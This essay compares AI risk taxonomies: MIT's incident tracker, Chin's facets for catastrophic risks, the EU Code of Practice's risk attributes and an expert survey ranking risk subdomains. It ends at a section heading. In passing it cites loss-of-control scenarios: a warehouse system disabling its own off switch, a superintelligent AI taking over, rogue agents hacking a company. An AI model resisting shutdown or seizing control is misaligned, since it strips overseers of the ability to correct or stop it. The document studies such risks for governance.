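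The models also differed in consistency. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 repeated its classifications 94 percent of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69 percent. Switching models could therefore change the database's statistics even if the incidents stayed the same. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35 percent of incidents in the EU's high-risk level, and the current version puts 26 percent there. New incidents may explain the fall, but a reader would have to compare the tags of the same incidents in both versions to be sure.

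For future versions, the team suggests that the model could score each of the seven domains for relevance to an incident instead of choosing one. Like a column for second choices in the repository, this would show users which classifications were close. Experts would have to provide the same scores for comparison, making seven judgements per incident instead of one.

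## Seven dimensions for six catastrophic risks

Incident databases can't include catastrophes that haven't happened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies six types of catastrophic risk. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control, in which an AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over; gradual loss of control, in which AI systems displace people from the economy until people lose their autonomy; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict over AI.

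Chin classifies each risk on seven facets, which the paper calls dimensions, and attaches safeguards to many of the values. The questions below paraphrase the paper's definitions.

| Facet | Question | Values | One of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Is it misuse or an accident? | Intentional / unintentional | Customer checks (intentional) |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something we don't want, or fail at something we do want? | Competent / incompetent | Capability evaluations (competent) |
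| Entity | Who or what does the risk come from? | Humans / AI / combination | Visibility into what AI agents do (AI) |
| Polarity | Does the harm come from one agent or from interactions among several? | Single-agent / multi-agent | Maps of interactions (multi-agent) |
| Linearity | Is the causal path direct, or does it involve feedback loops and cascades? | Linear / non-linear | Systems-theoretic process analysis (non-linear) |
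| Reach | Do the consequences stay mostly with those directly involved? | Internalized / externalized | Algorithmic impact assessments (externalized) |
| Order | Is the harm an initial effect, or an unintended consequence of one? | First-order / second-order | Evaluations of real-world effects (second-order) |

Mass unemployment caused by automation would be a first-order effect, for example, and the political unrest that follows would be second-order.

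Intent and entity also appear in MIT's Causal Taxonomy, but Chin has no facet for timing. Coders can apply the competency facet without deciding whose goal counts, a question MIT's definition of intent leaves open. When the warehouse system disables its own off switch, the coder only has to decide whether it succeeded at something people didn't want, which it did. Chin marks sudden loss of control as "competent" and its intent as "variable", because a system could carry out a catastrophic plan whether or not we would say it intended the catastrophe.

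The boundary of competency is also unclear. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, an earlier paper that Chin co-wrote, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note that a model that produces falsehoods could be described as able to write fiction or unable to tell the truth.

### Which facets separate the risks

Chin's summary table gives these profiles:

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
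|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalized | First |
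| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalized | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalized | Second |

"Variable" fills 9 of the 42 cells. Chin uses it where a facet isn't specifically relevant to a risk, but it also covers cases where several values are possible. Cyber offence is "variable" on entity because people or AI systems could carry out an attack. Like MIT's "Other", "variable" combines two situations in one residual value.

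We can measure how well the facets separate the six risks by comparing the risks in pairs, of which there are 15. We count a facet as separating two risks only when both have definite and different values. Linearity and reach each separate eight pairs, intent six, order five, polarity three, entity one and competency none. Together, the seven facets separate 13 pairs. Linearity, reach and entity alone separate the same 13, so the other four facets add detail but don't separate any more pairs.

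The two remaining pairs are cyber offence with CBRN weapons and cyber offence with sudden loss of control. In each pair, no definite values conflict, so only the "variable" entries distinguish the two risks.

These counts depend on which risks Chin selected. The paper includes CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because leading AI companies already test for the abilities behind them. Chin added the other three partly because they have distinct combinations of values. Competency would be more useful if the paper also covered ordinary accidents, such as a self-driving car crashing because it can't recognise an object.

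The profile of gradual loss of control is also uncertain. Chin's discussion of that risk lists competency and order as "variable", but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". The facets separate the same 13 pairs with either set of values, but capability evaluations follow from the profile only if "competent" is correct.

### Inheriting safeguards from a profile

The main practical reason for the facets is to help people choose safeguards. Someone who identifies a new risk can tag it with a value for each facet and start with the measures that Chin lists for those values.

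This works fairly well for biological weapons. Their "intentional" tag leads to know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies who its users are, and to measures that detect malicious use and secure the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that such outside controls matter because AI models built for biology cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so someone else has to decide who may use them and monitor that use.

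The use of AI for surveillance and authoritarian control is a harder test. Chin describes its profile as similar to that of CBRN weapons, so the same measures would apply, including customer checks, capability evaluations and government control of dual-use technology (technology with both peaceful and harmful uses). These could help if a private group wanted to spy on its opponents. But a government misusing AI may build its own model or force a company to supply one, and it may also be responsible for enforcing the controls. Courts and limits on state power would probably matter more, but the profile doesn't lead to them because "humans" covers both a lone terrorist and a head of state.

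A profile can also leave out a suitable method. Chin recommends systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for non-linear risks. Analysts using STPA map who or what controls a process and what feedback they receive, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. Sudden loss of control is "linear" in Chin's table, so its profile leads only to traditional risk management. However, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) applies STPA to loss of control and finds that badly timed actions could be especially hard to handle, because AI systems and their human controllers may work at very different speeds. That concern applies at least as much to a sudden takeover as to a gradual one.

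Finally, a suitable measure may not be enough. One developer's safety framework includes know-your-customer checks for users who need a lot of output, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework at 0 percent for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient.

### Why weapons count as "internalized"

The oddest value in the table is "internalized" for the reach of CBRN weapons. Chin defines internalized risks as those whose consequences fall mostly on people or organisations "directly involved in the chain of activity". But Chin's historical example is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, none of whom had any part in making or sending the anthrax.

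Chin marks environmental harm as externalized because its victims include people outside the value chain. By that test, harm from weapons is externalized too. An attack may directly involve its targets, but by the same reasoning pollution directly involves everyone who breathes it, and a pandemic would also reach people whom nobody targeted.

Other researchers classify these risks as Chin's definition suggests. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes externalities as uncompensated costs to third parties, and gives cyberattacks and severe misuse such as bioweapons as possible examples. Developers profit from powerful models, while other people are harmed by their misuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts, who likewise rated users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable groups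 for nearly all the risks they considered.

The likely explanation is in the 2024 paper. Gipiškis and colleagues objected that MIT's Domain Taxonomy mixes causes with effects, so they proposed a separate list of harms. Its two main branches are "direct harms", which result from an AI system's outputs or actions, and "negative externalities", which result from the resources needed to run AI or from other side effects of developing and using it. Dangerous content about weapons is a direct harm, while energy use and geopolitical conflict are externalities.

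Chin's values for reach match this older distinction. The four internalized risks all result from what AI systems produce or do, and the two externalized risks result from building the systems or competing over them. If Chin carried the distinction over, the values are consistent, but they classify risks by how AI causes the harm, while the new definition is based on who suffers it.

Changing the values to fit the definition would make the facet useless for this set of risks, because all six harm third parties and would therefore be externalized. Sudden loss of control and environmental damage would then have no conflicting values, although one is an AI takeover and the other is mainly about carbon emissions.

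A better taxonomy would keep the values, define the facet by whether the harm comes from the system's outputs, and add a facet for who suffers. The safeguards would need to change too. The "internalized" tag currently excludes impact assessments from the weapons profile, although a weapon's possible victims have a strong interest in such assessments.

### What a pathway adds to a profile

Chin supplements the profiles with *risk pathway models*, which trace a risk step by step from its source to the harm. The term comes from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which follows causal chains from an AI system's capabilities through intermediate states to effects on society. Chin first summarises each pathway as a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence, then draws a more detailed flowchart of one scenario.

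| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Model with CBRN capabilities | Someone releases a CBRN agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | Someone carries out an attack | Damage to critical infrastructure, among other effects |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
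| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centres | Use of carbon-intensive energy rises | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | Unstable relations between countries | Any trigger | International conflict and war |

The order of steps in a pathway matters, unlike the order of tags in a profile, because it shows where a safeguard could interrupt the chain. In Chin's biological scenario, developers can limit what a design tool can do, and public health authorities can reduce the severity of a pandemic after an attack. None of the specific measures attached to the weapons profile would lead an analyst to look for disease outbreaks, because no tag records that the weapon is a pathogen.

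*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends breaking pathways into discrete, measurable steps, which analysts can also use to estimate probabilities. Chin doesn't assign any, but an example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting a capable design tool, then a 10 percent chance of designing a working agent, a 10 percent chance of producing it and a 50 percent chance of releasing it. The chance of completing all four steps is

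0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. A customer check that halves the chance of getting the tool also halves the overall chance. If the attacker can easily switch to another tool, however, the check will barely reduce the first probability. The analyst needs to include that alternative route, which a tag such as "intentional" can't represent.

Pathways also handle combined crises better than tags do. Chin imagines an AI race that leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. A single entry for this scenario would mix intentional and unintentional steps. A pathway can include all the steps without giving the whole chain one value for intent.

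The three-part summary suits some risks better than others. Chin acknowledges that no single event triggers environmental harm, because it builds up continuously. In the geopolitical case, the event could be anything, and the summary doesn't mention AI. The AI race appears only in the longer flowchart, as the cause of the tension.

### Types of harm and their attributes

Chin's facets don't cover how long a harm lasts or whether it can be undone. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists more than 66 types of harm in 11 categories and describes reversibility, duration and victims separately. Its seven classes of victim range from individual people to ecosystems and social norms. An analyst who uses these classes can record that the victims of the anthrax deaths were living individuals without deciding whether the deaths were "internalized".

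But Khan and Prithula rank reversibility by category of harm instead of by case. They rank environmental harm as the least reversible of the 11 categories and financial or occupational harm as the most reversible. Damage to infrastructure ranks as less reversible than physical or medical harm, a category that includes both deaths and minor injuries. If every harm takes its category's rank, reversibility becomes a dependent facet that adds no information beyond the type of harm. Tagging the reversibility of each case separately would distinguish a death from a broken arm.

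The list of harms also still overlaps with the list of victims, and some harms overlap with each other. "Harm to animals" is a type of harm, while "animals" is a class of victim. Fraud appears under both corporate and personal financial harm, so a scam that empties a sole trader's bank account could go under either. Khan and Prithula tested their categories by asking whether removing one would make some harms impossible to express, and they call the categories orthogonal because all 11 passed. This test shows that each category is necessary, but two overlapping categories can both pass if each covers something the other doesn't.

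## Risk attributes in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

People can use Chin's attributes to choose safeguards for a risk. Under the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models, companies use similar attributes to decide whether they have to manage a risk at all. They check each risk against the attributes without having to assign it to just one.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Independent experts led the drafting and published three drafts before the final text in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of these models. The third chapter, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and its first appendix contains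 the risk attributes.

A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The chapter's lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

The Act is binding, but signing the Code is voluntary. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing in July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, and Meta refused. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign can prove compliance by other means but should expect stricter checks. Even for signatories, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that they have met their legal duties.

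The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025.

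The EU has since amended the Act, mostly by delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The Code itself seems unchanged, because the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets one of its commitments under the same number as in the July 2025 text.

### Types, characteristics and sources

The Act's definition of a systemic risk has three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm health, safety, security, rights or society. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider to the companies that build products on the model and their customers. The appendix separates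 these conditions and adds to them:

| Part of the appendix | Contents | What a provider does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Looks for candidate risks |
| Essential characteristics | The three conditions in the Act | Tests whether a candidate is systemic |
| Contributing characteristics | Grows with capabilities, grows with reach, high velocity, compounding or cascading, hard to reverse, asymmetric impact | Weighs the candidate further |
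| Sources | 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, 13 affordances and other factors | Looks for what could cause the risk |
| Specified risks | Four named risks | Assesses them in every case |

A risk has high velocity if harm can spread faster than people can respond. It is compounding or cascading if it can set off chain reactions or other systemic risks. It has asymmetric impact if a few people or events can do disproportionate harm, as when one person releases a pathogen.

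The first contributing characteristic, "capability-dependent", adds little to the first essential one. A risk specific to the most advanced capabilities must emerge at the frontier of capabilities, which is enough to count as capability-dependent. The definitions therefore make the two facets dependent.

Among the sources of risk, a capability is something the model can do, such as find software vulnerabilities. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as make up facts. An affordance is a feature of its configuration or setting, such as access to tools. Separating these sources from the risks avoids a fault in MIT's Domain Taxonomy, which includes a subdomain for dangerous capabilities in its list of harms.

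The four specified risks are:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

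### Screening a faulty software update

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a commentary by a company that hosts AI models, proposes that the Code of Practice include the risk of widespread failures from software written by an AI model. For example, a mistake in one update could shut down computers at banks, airlines and hospitals. The commentary compares this to the global outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike.

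The provider starts by compiling a list of possible risks, with the five types as prompts. It also has to consider incidents, near misses and data on how people use its models. The faulty update fits at least three types (safety, public security and society as a whole), but one is enough to put it on the list. The provider then checks its characteristics, perhaps with these answers:

| Characteristic | Does the faulty update have it? |
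|---|---|
| *Essential* | |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Debatable |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Yes, if banks and airlines stop working |
| Can spread at scale | Yes, if many companies use the same model |
| *Contributing* | |
| Grows with capabilities | Unclear, since better models make fewer mistakes but get more important work |
| Grows with reach | Yes |
| High velocity | Yes, since computers install updates quickly |
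| Compounding or cascading | Yes, since failed payments can hold up deliveries |
| Hard to reverse | Mostly no, although a hospital failure could cost lives |
| Asymmetric impact | Yes, since one mistake affects many organisations |

The decision depends on the first row. A provider could argue that weaker models and human programmers also write faulty code, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. Hugging Face treats such failures as a result of high-impact capabilities, because companies market these models as able to write secure code for critical systems. Hugging Face's argument seems stronger for code that nobody checks, since few hospitals would let a weak model write such code.

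The update clearly has four of the six contributing characteristics, but these can't settle whether the risk is systemic, because the Code sets no minimum number and gives no weights. Since the essential characteristics come from the legal definition, a risk that lacks one of them presumably isn't systemic, however quickly it spreads. In cases of doubt, signatories agree to interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of that definition and the probability and severity of the harm.

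The provider also looks at possible sources of the risk, which here include the model's ability to work autonomously, its lack of reliability, the number of business users and the level of human oversight. Unlike the characteristics, these help the provider decide what to change. For example, it could require a human review before code goes into a hospital's systems.

If the provider decides that the risk is systemic, it has to write scenarios, gather evidence, test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It also needs criteria for how much risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, these must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The harm from the faulty update comes from a mistake, so capability tiers suit it poorly, and the provider may use other criteria, such as a maximum rate of serious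 errors in tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead with the model.

A provider avoids all this work if it decides that the risk isn't systemic, so it has a reason to read the first test narrowly. The AI Office can ask to see records of key decisions, but the provider makes the first judgement itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter with a similar complaint, that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

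A negative answer can be revised later. The AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that, after release, providers can include usage data in their risk assessments, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. If such data showed that hundreds of hospitals had come to rely on the model's code, the provider would have grounds to screen the risk again.

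### How descriptions became tests

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was much closer to an ordinary faceted taxonomy. It described the nature of a risk by eight "dimensions", each with example values:

| Dimension in the first draft | Values | In the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Model capabilities, model distribution | Moved to sources |
| Actor | State, group, individual, autonomous AI agent, none | Dropped |
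| Intent | Intentional, unintentional | Dropped |
| Novelty | Precedented, unprecedented | Dropped |
| Probability-severity ratio | Low-impact high-probability, high-impact low-probability, high expected impact | Dropped, but providers estimate both |
| Velocity | Gradual, sudden, continuously changing | "High velocity" |
| Visibility | Overt, covert | Dropped |
| Course of events | Linear, recursive, compound, cascading | "Compounding or cascading" |

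If every risk had exactly one value on each dimension, these 23 values would give 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 2,880 possible profiles. The drafters described the values as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so a risk could have several values on one dimension. The final screen depends on three essential yes-or-no questions, which have eight possible sets of answers, and only one set makes a risk systemic.

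The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made the main change. The first draft listed three values for velocity, and the second kept only the worrying one. It did the same for the course of events, and added irreversibility and asymmetric impact. It dropped actor, intent, novelty and visibility without explaining why, but a likely reason is that they are poor tests of whether a risk is systemic. A risk is worse if it moves fast, other things being equal, but it isn't more systemic because an individual causes it instead of a group.

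The second draft also contained practical considerations, including whether major international frameworks recognise a risk and whether providers can assess it. These would have counted against new risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed them on the grounds that they could change and might depend on the company. The final text separated essential from contributing characteristics and added two more: whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities and whether it grows with the model's reach.

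Dropping actor and intent makes screening simpler but leaves less information for choosing safeguards. Chin, who drew on an earlier draft, kept both questions to help with that choice. The drafters noted in the first draft that measures might need to differ for intentional and unintentional risks. In the final text, intent appears mainly in descriptions of particular risks. Cyber offence, for example, includes making attacks easier for "malicious actors", while the CBRN risk has covered accidents as well as attacks since the third draft.

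### From six listed risks to four

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face objected that this was "a list without further structure", and that automated research could at best be a factor in other risks. The second draft moved automated research into the entry on losing human oversight, which is consistent with the objection, though the objection may not have prompted the change.

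Hugging Face's larger complaint was that the list mostly omitted unintentional harm from careless commercial use, while three of the six entries described risks that depend mainly on malicious users. It suspected that the drafters had favoured risks that large developers already discussed in their own safety policies, to the disadvantage of smaller developers. Hugging Face has an interest here, since many small developers use its platform, but it is right about the omission. The faulty update, for instance, fits none of the six entries well.

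Its alternative had three groups of risks: inappropriate deployment in critical settings, information security problems that come with scale, and larger-scale abuse. These groups overlap too. Hackers who use AI to search stolen files for passwords fit both the second and the third.

The third draft removed discrimination, leaving the four risks that appear in the final text. The drafters said they wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws dealt better with some of the other risks. The draft moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", which also included privacy.

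The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil society group, disputes both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT argues that the other laws have gaps. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers don't run one. CDT also argues that discrimination can result from advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

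The Act's wording supports the drafters, since the definition requires a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. But the dialect research shows why this requirement doesn't exclude discrimination as a whole. If prejudice increases with scale, discrimination is at least capability-dependent, and a provider would have to examine whether it also meets the stricter essential test.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the final text "tries to split the difference". The four specified risks still don't include risks to fundamental rights, but these are one of the five types of risk that providers must use to look for others. The examples providers must draw on include discrimination and privacy. A provider must now consider discrimination, but it can still conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

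### Where each listed risk ends

The final text describes the five types as "distinct but in some cases overlapping". The overlap does no harm, because a provider using the types as prompts only checks whether a risk fits at least one. The explanatory note in the third draft acknowledged some overlap among the optional risks and said it should not lead to duplicate work.

Overlap among the four specified risks is also fairly harmless. Uuk mentions a hack of Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents, which seems to involve both loss of control and cyber offence. Someone entering it in an incident database that allowed only one label would have to choose between them, but a provider under the Code must assess both risks and find both acceptable, so the choice of label would not change its obligations.

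The boundary between these four risks and all others matters much more, because capability tiers are compulsory only for the four. The cloned voice that emptied a bank account involves deception, but a single customer is neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker. A campaign of a million personalised scam calls probably counts as harmful manipulation, but the Code doesn't specify how many victims are required. The third draft named "large-scale fraud" in its definition of manipulation, but the final definition doesn't mention fraud. If a provider decides that a scam is outside the four risks, it still has to screen the risk, but it could then argue that weaker models can clone voices too.

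Providers can also miss a risk that could belong under two entries. For example, if a model writes phishing messages that trick office workers into revealing their passwords, the team that tests for manipulation may look only at political persuasion, while the cyber team looks only at software vulnerabilities. The third draft's glossary counted phishing as a cyberattack, but the final glossary doesn't define "cyberattack". Providers can avoid this problem by testing borderline cases under both entries, which the Code allows because it doesn't require each risk to be assigned to only one.

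## Asking experts to rank the repository's 24 subdomains

Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains of the Domain Taxonomy. They ran into a problem with overlap between subdomains. When experts estimate a probability for each subdomain, one imagined disaster can raise the estimates for two of them. Overlap causes less trouble for a company testing for risks, which loses only a little time if it tests the same risk under two subdomains.

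The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and may revise their own ratings. The first round took place in September 2025 and the next two in October and November. Between rounds, the team showed the experts charts of the ratings, one another's comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

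Experts rated only the subdomains they said they knew about, so each subdomain had its own panel. These ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each subdomain, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The team defined the levels for ten areas of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
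|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The other areas have no common unit. For democratic norms, for example, "catastrophic" means global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule.

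Experts assessed each subdomain under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep up their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### The most severe risks

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of catastrophe of at least 10 percent. These five had the highest average severity:

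| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

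With mitigations, five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. Three are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). Every risk had at least a 5 percent chance.

The order of the top five means little, since their average severities differ by only 0.05 points. They also aren't the five most likely catastrophes, because the table leaves out AI pursuing its own goals, which experts gave about a 17 percent chance, well above the figure for false information.

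For example, suppose one expert assigns 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points to the five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and another assigns 2, 8, 40, 38 and 12. Both have an average severity of 3.5, but the first expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the second at 12. A planner who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes should therefore use the catastrophe column.

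MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the results, sorts by that column by default. It describes the figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but the experts gave probabilities instead of choosing one level. The 21.5 percent is therefore the average probability they gave, not the share of them who expect a catastrophe.

The effect of mitigations is harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigation scenario briefly because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers, so they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, which could mean that these risks are easier to reduce or just that their estimates had more room to fall.

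### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk, and how responsible each actor is for addressing it. The vulnerability ratings add the missing facet for who suffers the harm.

Experts gave AI users and other affected people median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. They assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, again with medians of 4 or 5, and mostly gave affected people a 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the actors best placed to reduce the risks have too little incentive to do so, especially while developers compete.

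These ratings hardly vary from risk to risk, so the ratings for 14 economic sectors are more useful for telling risks apart. Experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors overall, but health care also scored high on loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. A hospital could use that result to decide what to check first.

"Responsibility" combined three questions in one rating: who can act, who ought to act, and whose actions contribute to the harm. One expert rated regulators as only minimally responsible for AI-enabled fraud, because judges aren't responsible for the crimes they try. Another expert could agree about judges and still give regulators a 5, because only regulators can force companies to act. The two would be answering different questions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the three. Three separate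 ratings would have shown where the experts really disagreed.

### One attack under several headings

Suppose two companies are racing to release a new model. One skips its safety tests, and a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen that kills two million people. This scenario fits "weapons and cyberattacks" because a person used AI to make a weapon. It also fits "dangerous capabilities" because the model was able to help, and arguably "competitive dynamics" because the race led the company to skip the tests. An expert who gives this scenario a 5 percent chance could reasonably include those 5 percentage points in all three estimates.

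In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues give a rule for separating the first two. Harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon belongs under weapons, while harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or an accident belongs under dangerous capabilities. They add that the two overlap in practice and that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

The rule might have helped the respondents somewhat, but the paper's account of the survey doesn't indicate that they received it. The team showed them the standard definition of each subdomain, and the definition of dangerous capabilities explicitly includes harm by malicious people. The repository's coders had to choose one subdomain per entry, but the team didn't ask the experts to assign each imagined event to only one.

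At least one expert put weapons under dangerous capabilities, commenting on that subdomain that AI-enhanced drones had caused extra casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Under the footnote's rule, these deaths belong under weapons because soldiers used the drones deliberately. Experts also gave the two risks almost the same chance of catastrophe, with and without mitigations. Many of them may have had the same attacks in mind for both, but two separate dangers could also get similar scores by coincidence.

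The paper is inconsistent about whether the categories overlap. According to a supplement, the team chose the taxonomy partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, which mattered because experts "needed to rate risks that were clearly distinct from one another". But the footnote says that Slattery and colleagues did not treat the categories as mutually exclusive, as they themselves report.

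Experts also disagreed about how to rate risks that mainly lead to other risks. One gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because other subdomains already cover its consequences. Both approaches are sensible, but an average that mixes them is hard to interpret because only some of the estimates include the harms a risk leads to.

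### What the five probabilities add up to

In a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers warn against combining the probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. We can still work out how much depends on the overlap. If we treat the panel's averages as one person's beliefs, the chance of at least one catastrophe from the top five risks could be any of the following:

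| How the five risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every catastrophe is also a case of dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| The five are independent | 63.0% |
| No two ever happen in the same five years | 89.9% |

The first figure is just the largest of the five, since the other four risks add no new catastrophes. The last is their sum. For the middle one, we multiply the chances that each catastrophe doesn't happen and subtract the result from 1:

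1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872) = 0.630

The true figure is probably below 63 percent, because the estimate double counts some risks and because shared causes make separate catastrophes more likely to happen together. For example, a race between companies could lead to both a huge cyberattack and a dangerous concentration of power. Defining the categories so that they don't overlap would remove the double counting but not this correlation, so nobody could simply add the figures even then.

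The chance of at least one catastrophe from just two risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons, depends heavily on how much they overlap. It is 21.5 percent if all the weapons catastrophes also count as dangerous capabilities, 38 percent if the two risks are independent, and 42.5 percent if they never coincide. If half of the weapons catastrophes also count as dangerous capabilities, and the two risks otherwise never coincide, subtracting that half gives 21.5 + 21.0 − 10.5 = 32 percent.

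A reader might instead combine the 18 risks that each have at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85). But if many of the 18 estimates describe the same few disasters, that figure would badly mislead a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

The University of Queensland (2026) erred in the other direction when it reported that the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability" of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years. This is true but too low as a summary, because someone who gives dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe can't give AI as a whole a lower one.

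### What entity and intent could have settled

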